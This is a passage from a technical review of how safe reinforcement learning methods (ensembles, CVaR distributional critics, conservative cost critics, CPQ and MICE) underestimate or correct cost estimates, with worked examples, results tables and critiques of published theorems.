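An auditor can instead measure the correlation of the errors directly. As in the previous section, the auditor resets the simulator to a few hundred saved states and runs the policy several times from each. Subtracting the average measured cost from each critic's estimate gives that critic's error, and ρ is the correlation between the critics' errors. Each state needs enough runs because chance variation in the measured average shifts every critic's error by the same amount, which makes the errors look more correlated than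 they are. The auditor can also use these data to check how often the bound is above the measured cost.

In *BCPPO*, Hou, Chen and Rui (2026) trained five cost critics alongside an on-policy PPO agent. To keep the critics different, they started each one from its own random weights and trained it on a random 80% of the samples in every batch.

Two features of this design still limit how different the critics can be. The program redraws the ignored samples at every update, so a critic that skips a sample once will probably train on it the next time. After five uses, the chance that a critic has never trained on a given sample is 0.2⁵, or 0.03%. All five critics also share one training target, which takes its estimate of later costs from a separate network. If that estimate is too low, all five critics learn the same error, and it does not show up as disagreement between them. CAL's separate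 targets are better in this respect because each critic carries forward its own errors.

Disagreement does carry some information about missing data. For 15 fixed policies, Hou and colleagues deleted one region of the training data, retrained the critics, and checked whether they disagreed more in that region. The score was the probability that a case from the deleted region has more disagreement than a case from elsewhere, with 0.5 expected by chance. It was 0.168 and 0.099 higher in two comparisons with control ensembles that had lost the same amount of data, and 0.126 and 0.110 higher in comparisons with controls trained with added noise in their targets. Disagreement therefore responds to gaps in the data, but not reliably enough to find them all. Hou and colleagues also warn that agreement "can reflect shared bias".

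Their experiments give weaker evidence on whether acting on the disagreement makes an agent safer. Removing the penalty on disagreement changed the balance between reward and cost differently in each of three tasks, and did not consistently increase risk. One likely reason is that the penalty was tiny. Its formula reduces to the standard deviation times 0.0022, whereas CAL multiplies it by 0.5. The penalty also acts only when λ is above zero, which was true in 0.1% of the logged updates on the Ant task. Using ten critics instead of five gave no clear gain.

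Other recent work either relies on chance to make cost critics differ or tries to diversify only the reward critics. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains several cost critics that differ only in their starting weights and learn from the same experience, as in CAL. It uses their disagreement to set a lower bound on cost, which encourages exploration, whereas CAL sets an upper bound. If the critics share errors, the lower bound would be too close to the mean, as CAL's upper bound is. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) uses random starting weights and a noisy optimiser to keep the critics in an ensemble different, but these critics estimate reward.

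A more promising idea for cost also comes from work on reward. *UNIQ* describes *EDAC*, a 2021 method for learning from stored data that penalises critics whose estimates have similar slopes with respect to the action. The policy exploits the slope of a critic's error, as the calculation in the second section showed. If four critics' error slopes were unrelated and equally steep, the mean squared slope of their average error would be a quarter of one critic's, and the policy's incentive to exploit the errors would shrink by the same factor. However, the penalty may also push critics apart where the data support a single answer, which would add errors. An engineer trying this on cost critics should therefore check that the error of their mean estimate falls, because an increase in disagreement alone would not show that the penalty had helped.

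### The same bound without new data

Errors that the critics share are hardest to fix in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset and never tries its own actions. The violations that would eventually reveal an underestimated cost in online training therefore don't appear until the policy is deployed.

*Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) applies CAL's formula in this setting with four critics and k = 2. Its method, DRCORL, first trains a diffusion model (a network that generates samples by gradually removing noise) to imitate the actions in the dataset. It then trains a simpler policy to earn more reward while staying close to that model.

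The UCB decides what the policy optimises at each step. Early in training, the rules are:

- If the bound is more than 20% below the cost limit, the policy pursues reward alone.
- If it is within 20% of the limit, the program combines the updates for reward and cost. When the two conflict, it first removes from each the part that works against the other.
- If it is more than 20% above the limit, the policy reduces cost alone.

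The 20% margins shrink to zero during training. The bound thus does what the multiplier update does in CAL, but the cost update follows the slope of the ordinary cost estimate. The bound does not stop the policy from exploiting errors in that slope. For that protection, DRCORL relies on keeping the policy near actions in the dataset and on an extra term in the critics' training that raises the estimated cost of the policy's own actions.

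Guo and colleagues report results on four velocity tasks with a cost limit of 10 per episode. In the table, the first number is the reward, scaled so that 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest episode rewards in the dataset. The second is the cost, scaled so that values below 1 count as safe. Behavioural cloning imitates the dataset. BCQ-Lagrangian combines an offline algorithm with a Lagrange multiplier, and CPQ trains its cost critic to estimate cost high.

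| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.99 / 4.36 | 0.98 / 19.04 | 0.76 / 12.14 | 0.78 / 5.38 |
| BCQ-Lagrangian | 0.99 / 8.40 | 1.06 / 63.94 | 0.81 / 14.92 | 0.80 / 0.07 |
| CPQ | −1.01 / 0.00 | 0.71 / 14.7 | 0.57 / 0.00 | 0.08 / 0.96 |
| DRCORL | 0.88 / 0.89 | 0.86 / 0.00 | 0.68 / 0.79 | 0.74 / 0.30 |

Of the seven methods compared, only DRCORL was safe on all four tasks. BCQ-Lagrangian beat it on both measures on Walker2D, but elsewhere its cost was many times the limit. Imitation cannot explain DRCORL's safety, since behavioural cloning was unsafe on every task.

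The bound may not explain it either. Guo and colleagues varied the cost limit and the weight that keeps the policy near the data, but not k, the use of the bound or the number of critics. The pessimistic critic training was active at the same time, so the ensemble could have contributed a great deal or almost nothing.

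## Critics that learn the whole distribution of costs

An ordinary cost critic predicts the average discounted cost that follows an action. A distributional critic predicts the whole distribution of possible costs, so the program can apply its cost limit to the bad outcomes. It raises the cost estimate where outcomes vary, whereas the ensembles in the previous section raise it where critics disagree. Distributional critics are often called conservative, but they help much less against underestimation than that description suggests.

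Yang and colleagues use an agent that makes two choices per episode to show why an average can be a poor safety limit. Each time, the agent can move, which has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or stay put, which has neither. The cost limit is 1.95 per episode. A policy that moves with probability 0.9 each time meets the limit on average, with a cost of 1.8, but in 81% of episodes it moves twice and exceeds the limit with a cost of 2.

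### Conditional value at risk

The usual measure of bad outcomes is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes:

CVaR_α(C) = E[C | C ≥ F⁻¹(1 − α)]

Here C is the random cumulative cost, and F⁻¹(1 − α) is the cost that only a fraction α of outcomes exceed. With α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average, and a smaller α makes the limit stricter. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy whose cost is 0 in 90 of 100 episodes and 100 in each of the other ten. Its average cost is 10, within a limit of 25, but its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 100.

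### Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic

Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), which Yang and colleagues published in 2021, is SAC-Lagrangian with a second cost network. One network estimates the average cost Q_c, using the same bootstrapped target as before. The other estimates the variance V of the cost from this recursion:

V(s, a) = c² − Q_c(s, a)² + 2γc·E[Q_c(s′, a′)] + γ²E[V(s′, a′)] + γ²E[Q_c(s′, a′)²]

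If Q_c is exact, we can substitute c + γE[Q_c(s′, a′)] for Q_c(s, a), and most of the terms cancel:

V(s, a) = γ²(E[V(s′, a′)] + Var[Q_c(s′, a′)])

The variance of the future cost is the average variance remaining after the next step plus the variance due to uncertainty about the next state and action, all discounted. Suppose a push-off is equally likely to lead to a good landing, with an average later cost of 1, or a bad one, with an average of 3, and the later cost has a variance of 3 in both cases. Uncertainty about the landing adds a variance of 1, so the variance at the push-off is 3 + 1 = 4, ignoring the discount.

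WCSAC then treats the cost as normally distributed, which gives CVaR a closed form:

CVaR_α = Q_c + α⁻¹φ(Φ⁻¹(α))√V

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative distribution function. At α = 0.5, Φ⁻¹(α) is 0 and φ(0) is 0.399, so the formula adds 0.80 standard deviations to the mean. At α = 0.1 it adds 1.75, and at α = 0.9 only 0.19. If a push-off has an average cost of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8, its CVaR is 2.14 at α = 0.5 and 2.90 at α = 0.1, so only the stricter setting puts it over the hopper's limit of 2.5.

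A programmer who copies the formula from a later paper should check it against these values and check that the added term disappears at α = 1. Tetteh and Fleming write Φ⁻¹(1 − α), which is equivalent because φ is symmetric.

The rest of the algorithm barely changes. The penalty in the policy update is λ times CVaR instead of λ times Q_c, and λ rises when the average CVaR over the batch exceeds d.

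### How well the variance critic learns

Training the variance network introduces an error that does not appear in the recursion. Yang and colleagues train both networks to reduce the 2-Wasserstein distance between the predicted and target distributions. For a single cost, the variance part of that loss is (√V − √V_target)², so the network learns the average of the targets' standard deviations. When the targets are noisy, this is lower than the square root of their average variance. In the landing example, a program that computes each target from one sampled landing gets 1 − 4 + 3 = 0 for the good landing and 9 − 4 + 3 = 8 for the bad one. The correct standard deviation is 2, but the network learns (0 + 2.83)/2, or 1.41. Single targets can also be negative, and clipping them at zero raises the estimate, so the direction of the net error depends on the task.

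Errors in the mean critic also affect the variance estimate. If Q̂_c is 2.5 and its target is 2.4, the variance target falls by 0.49. A recurring error in the variance targets can grow by a factor of 1/(1 − γ²), which is about 50 at γ = 0.99.

Wu and colleagues report that a variance learned by bootstrapping was less stable than the variance of an ensemble. This is plausible because a program computes an ensemble's standard deviation directly from the critics' outputs, with no recursion of its own. CAL's advantage over WCSAC in their benchmarks is weaker evidence, since the two methods differ in other ways too. However, the ensemble's variance measures disagreement among the critics rather than variation in the costs. If all the critics give the same estimate for a dangerous gamble, that variance is zero, so it cannot replace V for an engineer who cares about the worst episodes.

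### WCSAC in Safety Gym

Yang and colleagues tested WCSAC on a simulated robot that drives to a goal past hazardous areas. Each step inside a hazard had a cost of 1, and the limit was 15 per episode. They trained each agent for 3 million steps with three random seeds, and ran each of the three trained policies 100 times in the environment with fixed hazards. The table gives the average cost over all runs, over the worst half and over the worst tenth.

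| Agent | All runs | Worst half | Worst tenth | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no constraint | 21.7 | 42.8 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| CPO | 16.3 | 32.5 | 58.3 | 0.84 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 14.3 | 28.6 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.9 | 4.2 | 8.4 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.1 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

SAC-Lagrangian met its cost limit on average, but the cost in its worst tenth of episodes was more than nine times the limit. Each WCSAC agent met the limit at its own α. Only the one trained at α = 0.1 kept the cost in its worst tenth of episodes below 15, but it had the lowest return of the six agents.

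The improvement at α = 0.9 is larger than the formula can easily explain. That agent adds only 0.19 standard deviations to its cost estimate, yet its average cost is less than a third of SAC-Lagrangian's. With three seeds per method, the difference could well be due to chance. The worst tenth is only 30 runs, which could all come from one badly trained policy.

The table also suggests that the costs are not normally distributed. For SAC-Lagrangian and the two most cautious WCSAC agents, the average cost in the worst tenth of runs is about ten times the overall average, so almost all the cost came from those runs. If one run in ten has a cost of 14 and the rest have zero, the mean is 1.4 and the standard deviation is 4.2, so the Gaussian formula gives a CVaR of 8.8 at α = 0.1. The correct value is 14, so even a critic with a perfect mean and variance would underestimate the tail by more than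 a third.

### From a normal distribution to quantiles

*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with a Distributional Safety Critic* (Yang, Simão, Tindemans and Spaan, *Machine Learning*, 2023) presents a second version of WCSAC. This version's cost critic can learn quantiles, so it does not have to assume a shape for the cost distribution. According to *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, the critic is an implicit quantile network, which takes a probability τ as an extra input and returns the cost that a fraction τ of outcomes stay below. Other quantile critics return a fixed list of quantiles.

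Both kinds learn by minimizing an asymmetric loss. For τ = 0.9, the loss is 0.9 per unit when the estimate is below a target and 0.1 per unit when it is above, so the total is lowest when a tenth of the targets lie above the estimate. Averaging the quantiles in the upper tail then gives CVaR. With 32 evenly spaced quantiles and α = 0.25, these are the highest eight.

It is easy to divide by the wrong number when averaging the upper quantiles. Li and colleagues' printed formula for their exploration bound sums the upper quantiles but divides by the total number of quantiles. Taken literally, the formula gives an estimate of 1 when there are 32 quantiles and the upper eight average 4. An auditor should check which divisor the code uses.

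Quantiles can miss rare costs. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of a cost of 10 and otherwise costs nothing. The highest of 32 evenly spaced quantiles is at 98.4%, where the cost is still zero, so an exact fit returns 32 zeros and an average of 0 instead of 0.1. Many programs use the quantile Huber loss, a smoothed version of the quantile loss that is quadratic for small errors. With a threshold of 1, the average in this example is about 0.045, still less than half the true value. Implicit quantile networks avoid the fixed grid, but they must still learn the far tail from the few transitions that reach it.

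A quantile critic also measures risk from a single state, which can differ considerably from the risk of a whole episode. Kim, Lee and Oh (2023), in *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints*, trained quantile WCSAC on four Safety Gym tasks with five seeds. Its costs hardly changed between α = 0.25 and α = 1, which they attribute to the constraint averaging the CVaR of many states. For example, if half the episodes have a harmless layout that always costs 0 and half have a crowded one that always costs 5, the cost is certain from every state once the robot can see the layout. The average CVaR is then 2.5 at every α, although the episodes in the worse half each cost 5.

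The mismatch can also make an agent too cautious. If the hopper speeds at random on a fixed share of its steps, the number of speeding steps varies much more, relative to its average, over the hundred or so steps that the discounted sum covers than over a full episode of a thousand. An accurate critic with α = 0.1 would hold the hopper to about 12 speeding steps per episode. The worst tenth of its episodes would then average about 18, which is below the limit of 25.

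### Dropping the lowest quantiles

Kuznetsov and colleagues use quantiles to correct the estimate itself in *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics* (2020). Their method, truncated quantile critics (TQC), was designed for reward. It pools the next-step quantiles of all the critics, sorts them and discards a set number of the highest. Every critic then trains toward the remaining quantiles.

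For cost, the program has to discard the lowest quantiles, as Li and colleagues do in their agent COX-Q. If one critic predicts costs of 0, 1, 2 and 5 at the next step, and another predicts 0, 2, 3 and 7, the pooled average is 2.5. Discarding the two zeros raises it to 3.33.

Like any pessimism in a bootstrapped target, this correction accumulates. It shrinks somewhat during training, though, because discarding low quantiles narrows the distribution the critics learn. The number of discarded quantiles still has to be chosen carefully. *Automating Control of Overestimation Bias for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that TQC is sensitive to this number and that the best value differs between environments.

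Li and colleagues discard low cost quantiles in their velocity tasks, and they say this truncation helped bring test costs well below the limit. In the navigation tasks they keep all the quantiles, because truncating too many can suppress learning when costs and goal rewards are sparse. The policy and the multiplier there use a CVaR-based upper bound instead. Discarding low quantiles therefore cannot explain the near-zero bias that COX-Q eventually reached in navigation, which Li and colleagues attribute to the pooling. But pooling also gives all the critics a common target, and Li and colleagues warn that this may make the critics less diverse on unfamiliar data, which would make their disagreement a less reliable sign of error.

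Truncation raises the estimate more when the pooled quantiles are more widely spread, whatever causes the spread. The quantiles for a risky action are widely spread even when both critics are perfect, so truncation raises an estimate that was already right. It also fails to correct the estimate for a predictable action if both critics produce the same wrong number.

### Tail risk and estimation error

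The same problem affects every method that relies on the spread of outcomes. CVaR guards against aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness that remains however much data the agent gathers, but underestimation is an error in the critic. If bootstrapping and selection make every target too low by 1, the critic learns a distribution with the right shape, but its mean, its 90th percentile and its CVaR at every α are all too low by 1.

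The hopper example shows how a CVaR constraint can hide such an error. Suppose the critic underestimates the mean by 1 but gets the variance right, and training settles where the estimated CVaR equals the limit of 2.5. In one version, the hopper speeds at random, independently at each step. In the other, it speeds at regular intervals, so its state determines its future cost exactly. The table gives the true number of speeding steps per episode, calculated with the Gaussian formula, for comparison with the limit of 25.

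| α | Speeding at random moments | Speeding at regular intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 35 |
| 0.5 | 26 | 35 |
| 0.1 | 18 | 35 |

With random speeding, the risk margin happens to offset most of the bias at α = 0.5 and more than all of it at α = 0.1. With regular speeding there is no spread, so the margin is zero and nothing offsets the bias. Even the policy with 18 in the bottom row fails the engineer's chosen standard, because its true CVaR is 3.5, which exceeds the limit by exactly the critic's bias.

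A CVaR margin remains as long as outcomes vary, unlike an ensemble's margin, which shrinks as the critics come to agree. An engineer who lowers α to compensate for a bad critic therefore keeps losing reward after the critic has improved.

An auditor can test the predicted distribution with the same evaluation episodes used to measure the bias. At each visited state, the auditor records whether the observed discounted cost exceeds the critic's 90th percentile, which should happen about 10% of the time. If the cost is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1.1 and the critic's predictions are too low by 1, about 35% of costs would exceed that percentile. A critic with the right mean but too narrow a spread would also fail, so the auditor needs the mean bias to tell the two faults apart.

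Kim and colleagues offer some evidence that bootstrapping distorts the tail. They argue that one-step targets can heavily bias a distributional critic, and their agent uses targets that blend observed costs over many steps with the critic's predictions. When they gave longer stretches of observed costs more weight on a goal-reaching task, constraint violations fell, which they attribute to lower bias. Reward also fell, so the policy may simply have become more conservative.

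### Safe Langevin Soft Actor-Critic

*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (SL-SAC), from 2026, combines a quantile critic with a multiplier λ that does not depend on it. The policy update penalises the critic's CVaR, as in WCSAC, but SL-SAC adjusts λ by comparing the limit with the average of the worst episode costs in a recent window. According to the paper, a WCSAC critic that underestimates the tail early in training also keeps λ too low. Using measured costs removes that problem, but the policy can still exploit the critic's errors.

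The experiments covered ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a limit of 25, α = 0.5, five seeds and 30 test episodes. The comparison uses the quantile version of WCSAC. The table shows the return followed by the average episode cost for six of the tasks.

| Task | SAC-Lagrangian | WCSAC | SL-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,707 / 13.7 | 2,846 / 10.6 | 3,104 / 3.6 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,777 / 7.2 | 2,814 / 0.0 | 2,828 / 0.0 |
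| Walker2d | 2,582 / 28.2 | 2,705 / 29.1 | 3,004 / 5.1 |
| Hopper | 935 / 18.6 | 1,040 / 15.4 | 1,293 / 12.5 |
| CarGoal1 | 11.9 / 17.3 | 10.3 / 6.8 | 22.2 / 10.1 |
| PointGoal1 | 15.0 / 20.0 | 5.5 / 3.2 | 11.0 / 16.9 |

SL-SAC had the lowest cost of the six off-policy methods on seven of the ten tasks, counting a tie with WCSAC on HalfCheetah. The main table reports average costs and omits the tail, which is surprising for a method built to control the worst episodes. SL-SAC also trains its reward critics with a noisy optimiser, so it is unclear what caused its lead over WCSAC. Adding the same noise to the cost critic's training made that critic less stable.

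In a separate test, lowering α from 1 to 0.2 reduced cost, while the agent trained at α = 1 often stayed near the limit or exceeded it. A smaller α makes both the policy's penalty and the multiplier's signal stricter. A lower limit on average cost might have had the same effect.

The paper proves that the error in CVaR is at most δ/√α, where δ is the root-mean-square error of the quantiles. The bound is 1.4δ at α = 0.5 and 3.2δ at α = 0.1, so the error can be larger at stricter risk levels. To guarantee safety, the program would have to lower the limit by that amount. SL-SAC keeps the original limit, on the grounds that the critic's training loss soon becomes small. But that loss is measured against the critic's own bootstrapped targets, so it can be small even when the critic is heavily biased.

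Another theorem bounds the probability of exceeding the limit, but its proof changes the meaning of α partway through. If α is the fraction of worst outcomes and the tail is exponential, the bound should be α/e, but the paper prints (1 − α)/e. The two are equal at α = 0.5, the value used in the main experiments. At α = 0.1, α/e is about 4% and (1 − α)/e is about 33%.

### When the worst episodes stay unsafe

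To measure the tail directly, Tetteh and Fleming ran each trained policy for 100 episodes and averaged the costs of the ten most costly. They called a policy tail-safe if that average was within the limit of 25. On three navigation tasks, none of five standard algorithms produced a tail-safe policy, and the ten most costly episodes averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. On PointGoal1, for example, CPO's average cost was 19, which is within the limit, but its ten most costly episodes averaged 139.

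They then compared WCSAC with SAC-Lagrangian and with their own agent, OQ-SAC, on four locomotion tasks. OQ-SAC has three quantile cost critics and a fixed multiplier. During data collection, it shifts its actions toward higher estimated reward and lower estimated cost. The table gives the return and the average cost of the worst tenth.

| Task | WCSAC | SAC-Lagrangian | OQ-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
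| HalfCheetah | 2,756 / 0 | 3,255 / 597 | 2,868 / 0 |
| Ant | −683 / 4.5 | 2,909 / 6.1 | 2,656 / 0.9 |
| Walker2d | 481 / 34.3 | 1,273 / 6.8 | 1,617 / 10.7 |
| Hopper | 1,016 / 179.8 | 1,164 / 97 | 877 / 1.0 |

WCSAC was tail-safe on every seed for HalfCheetah and Ant, though its return on Ant was negative. On Hopper, its worst episodes had costs seven times the limit. These results do not show how well WCSAC performs in general. Tetteh and Fleming used the Gaussian version at α = 0.1 and fixed λ at 5 on every task, whereas the published algorithm adjusts λ. OQ-SAC's multipliers were also fixed, but at values from 20 to 30 depending on the task. WCSAC had a return of 2,846 on Ant in the SL-SAC experiments, so its performance depends heavily on the implementation.

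Modelling the tail was also unnecessary on the two tasks tested, HalfCheetah and Hopper. OQ-SAC remained tail-safe on every seed of both when its policy penalised the average of all 16 cost quantiles instead of the highest four. SAC-Lagrangian also became tail-safe on both when trained with a limit of 10 or 5 instead of 25, although this was tried with only one seed.

Tetteh and Fleming tested 16 constrained configurations on PointGoal1, including some with a quantile critic and CVaR penalty, and none worked. As the penalties grew, return fell toward zero while the worst tenth of episodes still had a cost of more than about 130. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the hazards may occupy places the robot has to cross. A critic that ranks dangerous actions as safer than harmless ones would produce the same pattern. Measuring the critic's error at the states these policies visit would help separate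 the two explanations, but Tetteh and Fleming report only returns and episode costs.

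## Training targets that raise the estimated cost

A programmer can also raise cost estimates by adding a term to the critic's training that increases its output for chosen actions or states. Unlike the corrections from ensembles and quantile critics, this method does not depend on spread in the estimates, but the programmer has to decide which estimates to raise and how strongly.

### Conservative Safety Critics

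*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) started this approach by adapting conservative Q-learning, a method designed for learning from stored data. Conservative Q-learning uses an extra term to keep the estimated reward low for actions that the data do not support. The paper reverses the sign of that term to keep the estimated cost high.

In their setting, a catastrophic failure has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, and every other step costs 0. The critic therefore estimates the probability of failure, and the limit χ is the failure probability allowed per episode. The critic trains to minimise

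α(E_buffer[Q̂_c(s, a)] − E_policy[Q̂_c(s, a)]) + ½E[(Q̂_c(s, a) − target)²]

The first two averages both use states from the buffer, one with the stored actions and the other with fresh actions from the current policy. Minimising the loss raises the cost estimates at the policy's actions and lowers them at the stored ones, while the squared term keeps them near the usual bootstrapped target. The weight α sets how strongly the estimates are raised and lowered.

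For a simple table of values, setting the derivative of this loss to zero gives

Q̂_c(s, a) = target + α(π(a|s)/π_buffer(a|s) − 1)

where π_buffer(a|s) is the share of stored actions in state s that are a. Suppose 20% of the hopper's stored push-offs are fast, but the current policy picks a fast one 60% of the time. With α = 0.1, the estimate for a fast push-off rises by 0.2 and the estimate for a slow one falls by 0.05. At the policy's own mix of actions, the average rise is 0.1. If the same thing happens in every state, bootstrapping multiplies that by 100 at γ = 0.99, and the result is four times the hopper's limit of 2.5. An engineer would need a much smaller α.

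The term raises the estimated cost of actions that the policy has moved toward, which are also the actions whose cost the critic underestimates because of the selection effect. But it raises the estimate just as much for a push-off that is safe as for one that only looks safe. It also lowers the estimates for actions the policy has abandoned, by up to α per update, even if the policy abandoned them because they were dangerous. The term has no effect if the policy chooses actions in the same proportions as they appear in the buffer.

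The agent also uses the critic when it acts. It samples up to 100 actions from the policy and executes the one with the lowest estimated cost, whether or not any of them passes a safety threshold. The threshold is (1 − γ) times the gap between χ and the previous round's failure rate, so it is at most 0.0003 when χ = 0.03 and γ = 0.99. With independent errors, the lowest of 100 estimates would be too low by 2.51 standard deviations on average, and the conservative term must also offset this underestimate.

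### What the guarantee assumes

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the failure probability after each policy update is at most

χ + e − R/(1 − γ) + γM√(2D)/(1 − γ)²

Here, e is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, R is the average amount by which the critic overestimates the cost advantage of the policy's actions, and D limits how far one update can move the policy. M is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. The third term is the benefit of a pessimistic critic, and the last is the penalty for changing the policy.

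The theorem requires R to be positive, which means the critic must already overestimate. To keep the expression below χ, R must outweigh the last term. The program cannot compute M before the update, so the proof uses its largest possible value, 2. With γ = 0.99 and D = 0.01, R would have to exceed 28. But the program caps the critic's output at 1, so R cannot exceed 2. The worst-case condition can hold only if D is below about 0.00005, which would make learning very slow. M is probably far below 2 in practice, but the guarantee would then depend on a value nobody has measured. The proof also assumes that every executed action passes the threshold, but when no action passes, the agent still executes the one with the lowest estimate.

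The experimental results are more encouraging than the theorem. The experiments covered five simulated tasks with four random seeds: a point robot and a car avoiding traps in a maze, a robot arm pushing a block without toppling it, the same arm keeping a block inside a boundary, and a four-legged robot walking without falling. With χ = 0.03, the agent failed significantly less often during training than CPO or an agent whose safety critic used an ensemble, and its reward was comparable or better. Bharadhwaj and colleagues report a reduction in failure rate of up to 50%. The other two methods also came close to zero failures, but took longer to do so.

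The comparison with the ensemble agent comes closest here to testing the loss, because that agent also had a safety critic but trained it without the conservative term. However, the main results cover failures and rewards, not the critic's error. Even with χ set to 0, there were quite a few failures early in training, which Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute to the critic's errors at that stage. The critic can learn to recognize failure only after the agent has failed a few times.

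### Learning costs from a fixed dataset

The problem is worse when the agent learns only from stored data, because it experiences no new violations that would correct the critic. The policy can exploit the same error throughout training, while bootstrapping spreads that error to earlier states.

*Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zhan and Zhu, 2021) argues that training an ordinary cost critic and forcing the policy to stay close to the data fails when the dataset mixes safe and unsafe behaviour, because a policy that matches the data also copies its unsafe actions. Deleting the unsafe episodes would help, but it would also delete much of the high-reward behaviour.

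Their method, CPQ, treats unfamiliar actions as if they were unsafe:

1. Before training the policy, the program fits a variational autoencoder to the dataset. This network compresses each action, given its state, into a short code, and typical actions get codes that resemble draws from a standard normal distribution.

2. During training, the program samples several actions from the policy in each stored state and flags those whose codes are far from that distribution.

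3. The cost critic minimises its usual squared error minus α times its average estimate at the flagged actions. The program tunes α to bring those estimates up to 1.5 times the cost limit.

4. The reward critic counts the future reward after an action as zero if the action's estimated cost is over the limit. The policy update applies the same rule.

CPQ has no multiplier λ in its policy update. Xu and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that the raised cost critic worked poorly in an ordinary Lagrangian update. This makes sense, because λ multiplies the size of the estimated cost, and the raised values are artificial. For the hopper, an unfamiliar push-off with a true cost of 1 would get an estimate of about 3.75. Step 4 only checks whether this is above 2.5, but a Lagrangian agent would multiply the full 3.75 by λ as a penalty and might also raise λ in every state. The zero in step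 4 is pessimistic only if rewards cannot be negative, as the paper assumes. With negative rewards, an unsafe action could look better than a safe one.

CPQ's two theorems guarantee less than the method aims for. The first shows that a large enough α puts all the flagged actions over the limit, provided that every flagged action appears somewhere in the data. The second shows only that the policy's *estimated* cost ends up within the limit. CPQ does not deliberately raise the estimates for familiar actions, so if the critic underestimates the cost of one, the true cost can still be too high.

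Xu and colleagues tested CPQ on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, with joint torque as the cost and a limit of 30. Each dataset had two million transitions, half from a safe policy and half from an unsafe one. CPQ earned more reward than two offline algorithms with Lagrange multipliers and stayed within the limit. Its cost was sometimes well below the limit because the autoencoder wrongly classified some familiar actions as unfamiliar.

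CPQ did worse in later tests. In Guo and colleagues' comparison, it was far too permissive on HalfCheetah and far too cautious on Ant, as one would expect if its performance depends on how well the autoencoder separates familiar from unfamiliar actions.

In *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a transformer to generate actions like those in the dataset, and add a penalty from learned reward and cost critics that favours high return and few violations. They report that the method consistently beat strong safe offline methods on 38 tasks from the DSRL benchmark and adapted to new cost limits without retraining. Imitating the data leaves the policy less room to exploit the cost critic's errors, but the penalty still relies on that critic. Their theoretical analysis covers only nearly deterministic environments.

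### A memory of unsafe states

Gao and colleagues raise the estimated cost near states that have already proved unsafe. Their method, Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation (MICE), has versions for CPO and PID-Lagrangian, the two on-policy methods whose critics they had found to underestimate cost.

The program stores the states in which the latest policy incurred a cost. To save computation, it first multiplies each state by a fixed random matrix, which shortens the vector but roughly preserves distances. For each new state, it finds the ten nearest stored states and computes an extra, "intrinsic" cost:

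c_I = √(sum of K over the ten states), where K = 0.001/(distance² + 0.001)

If all ten are identical to the new state, c_I is √10, or 3.16. If all ten are at a distance of 0.1 it is 0.95, and at a distance of 1 it is 0.10. (The program then normalises these values.) The cost critic trains toward

c + βc_I + γQ̂_c(s′, a′)

where β is the weight on the intrinsic cost. A hopper just below its speed threshold incurs no cost from the environment, but it resembles stored states just above the threshold, so its target rises anyway. Bootstrapping then carries the warning back to the push-off that produced the speed.

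A fixed β would leave the critic permanently too high. After the nth update, MICE therefore resets the weight using the critic's measured bias ε_n:

β ← max(0, γⁿ(β − αε_n/c_I))

Here α is the critic's step size. In the derivation, ε_n is the gap between the estimate and the optimal cost value. In practice, the program compares the estimate with the discounted cost measured under the current policy, as an auditor would. If β = 1, α = 0.1, c_I = 0.5 and the critic is too low by 1, the expression in the inner brackets is 1.2, so the weight grows. If the critic is too high by 1, the expression is 0.8.

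The factor γⁿ shrinks the intrinsic cost even if the critic remains biased. If the formula is taken literally, with γ = 0.99 and a critic whose estimates stay too low by 1 in this example, β would be about 0.12 after 100 updates and 0.001 after 500. An engineer who uses the formula should therefore plot β alongside the measured bias, because the intrinsic cost does almost nothing to correct a critic that still underestimates late in training.

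### The MICE theorems

The bound on violations in MICE is similar to the one for conservative safety critics. After an update, the true discounted cost is at most

d − I + γM√(2D)/(1 − γ)²

where I is the expected discounted sum of βc_I under the new policy. CPO has the same bound without I, so the intrinsic cost acts as a safety margin. The margin is small next to the last term, though. With γ = 0.99, D = 0.01 and M = 0.1, the last term is 140, while the hopper's limit is 2.5. The proof also uses exact cost values in place of the critic's estimates. It shows what the extra cost does for an agent with a perfect critic, and leaves out the underestimation that MICE is meant to fix.

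A second theorem states that the critic converges to the optimal cost values. Its conditions include a finite number of states and actions, a lookup table instead of a neural network, suitably shrinking learning rates, finite variance in the combined cost, and infinitely many visits to every state-action pair. A robot with continuous joints and a neural network cannot meet the first two conditions. The last condition would also require the agent to take every dangerous action infinitely often.

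### MICE in practice

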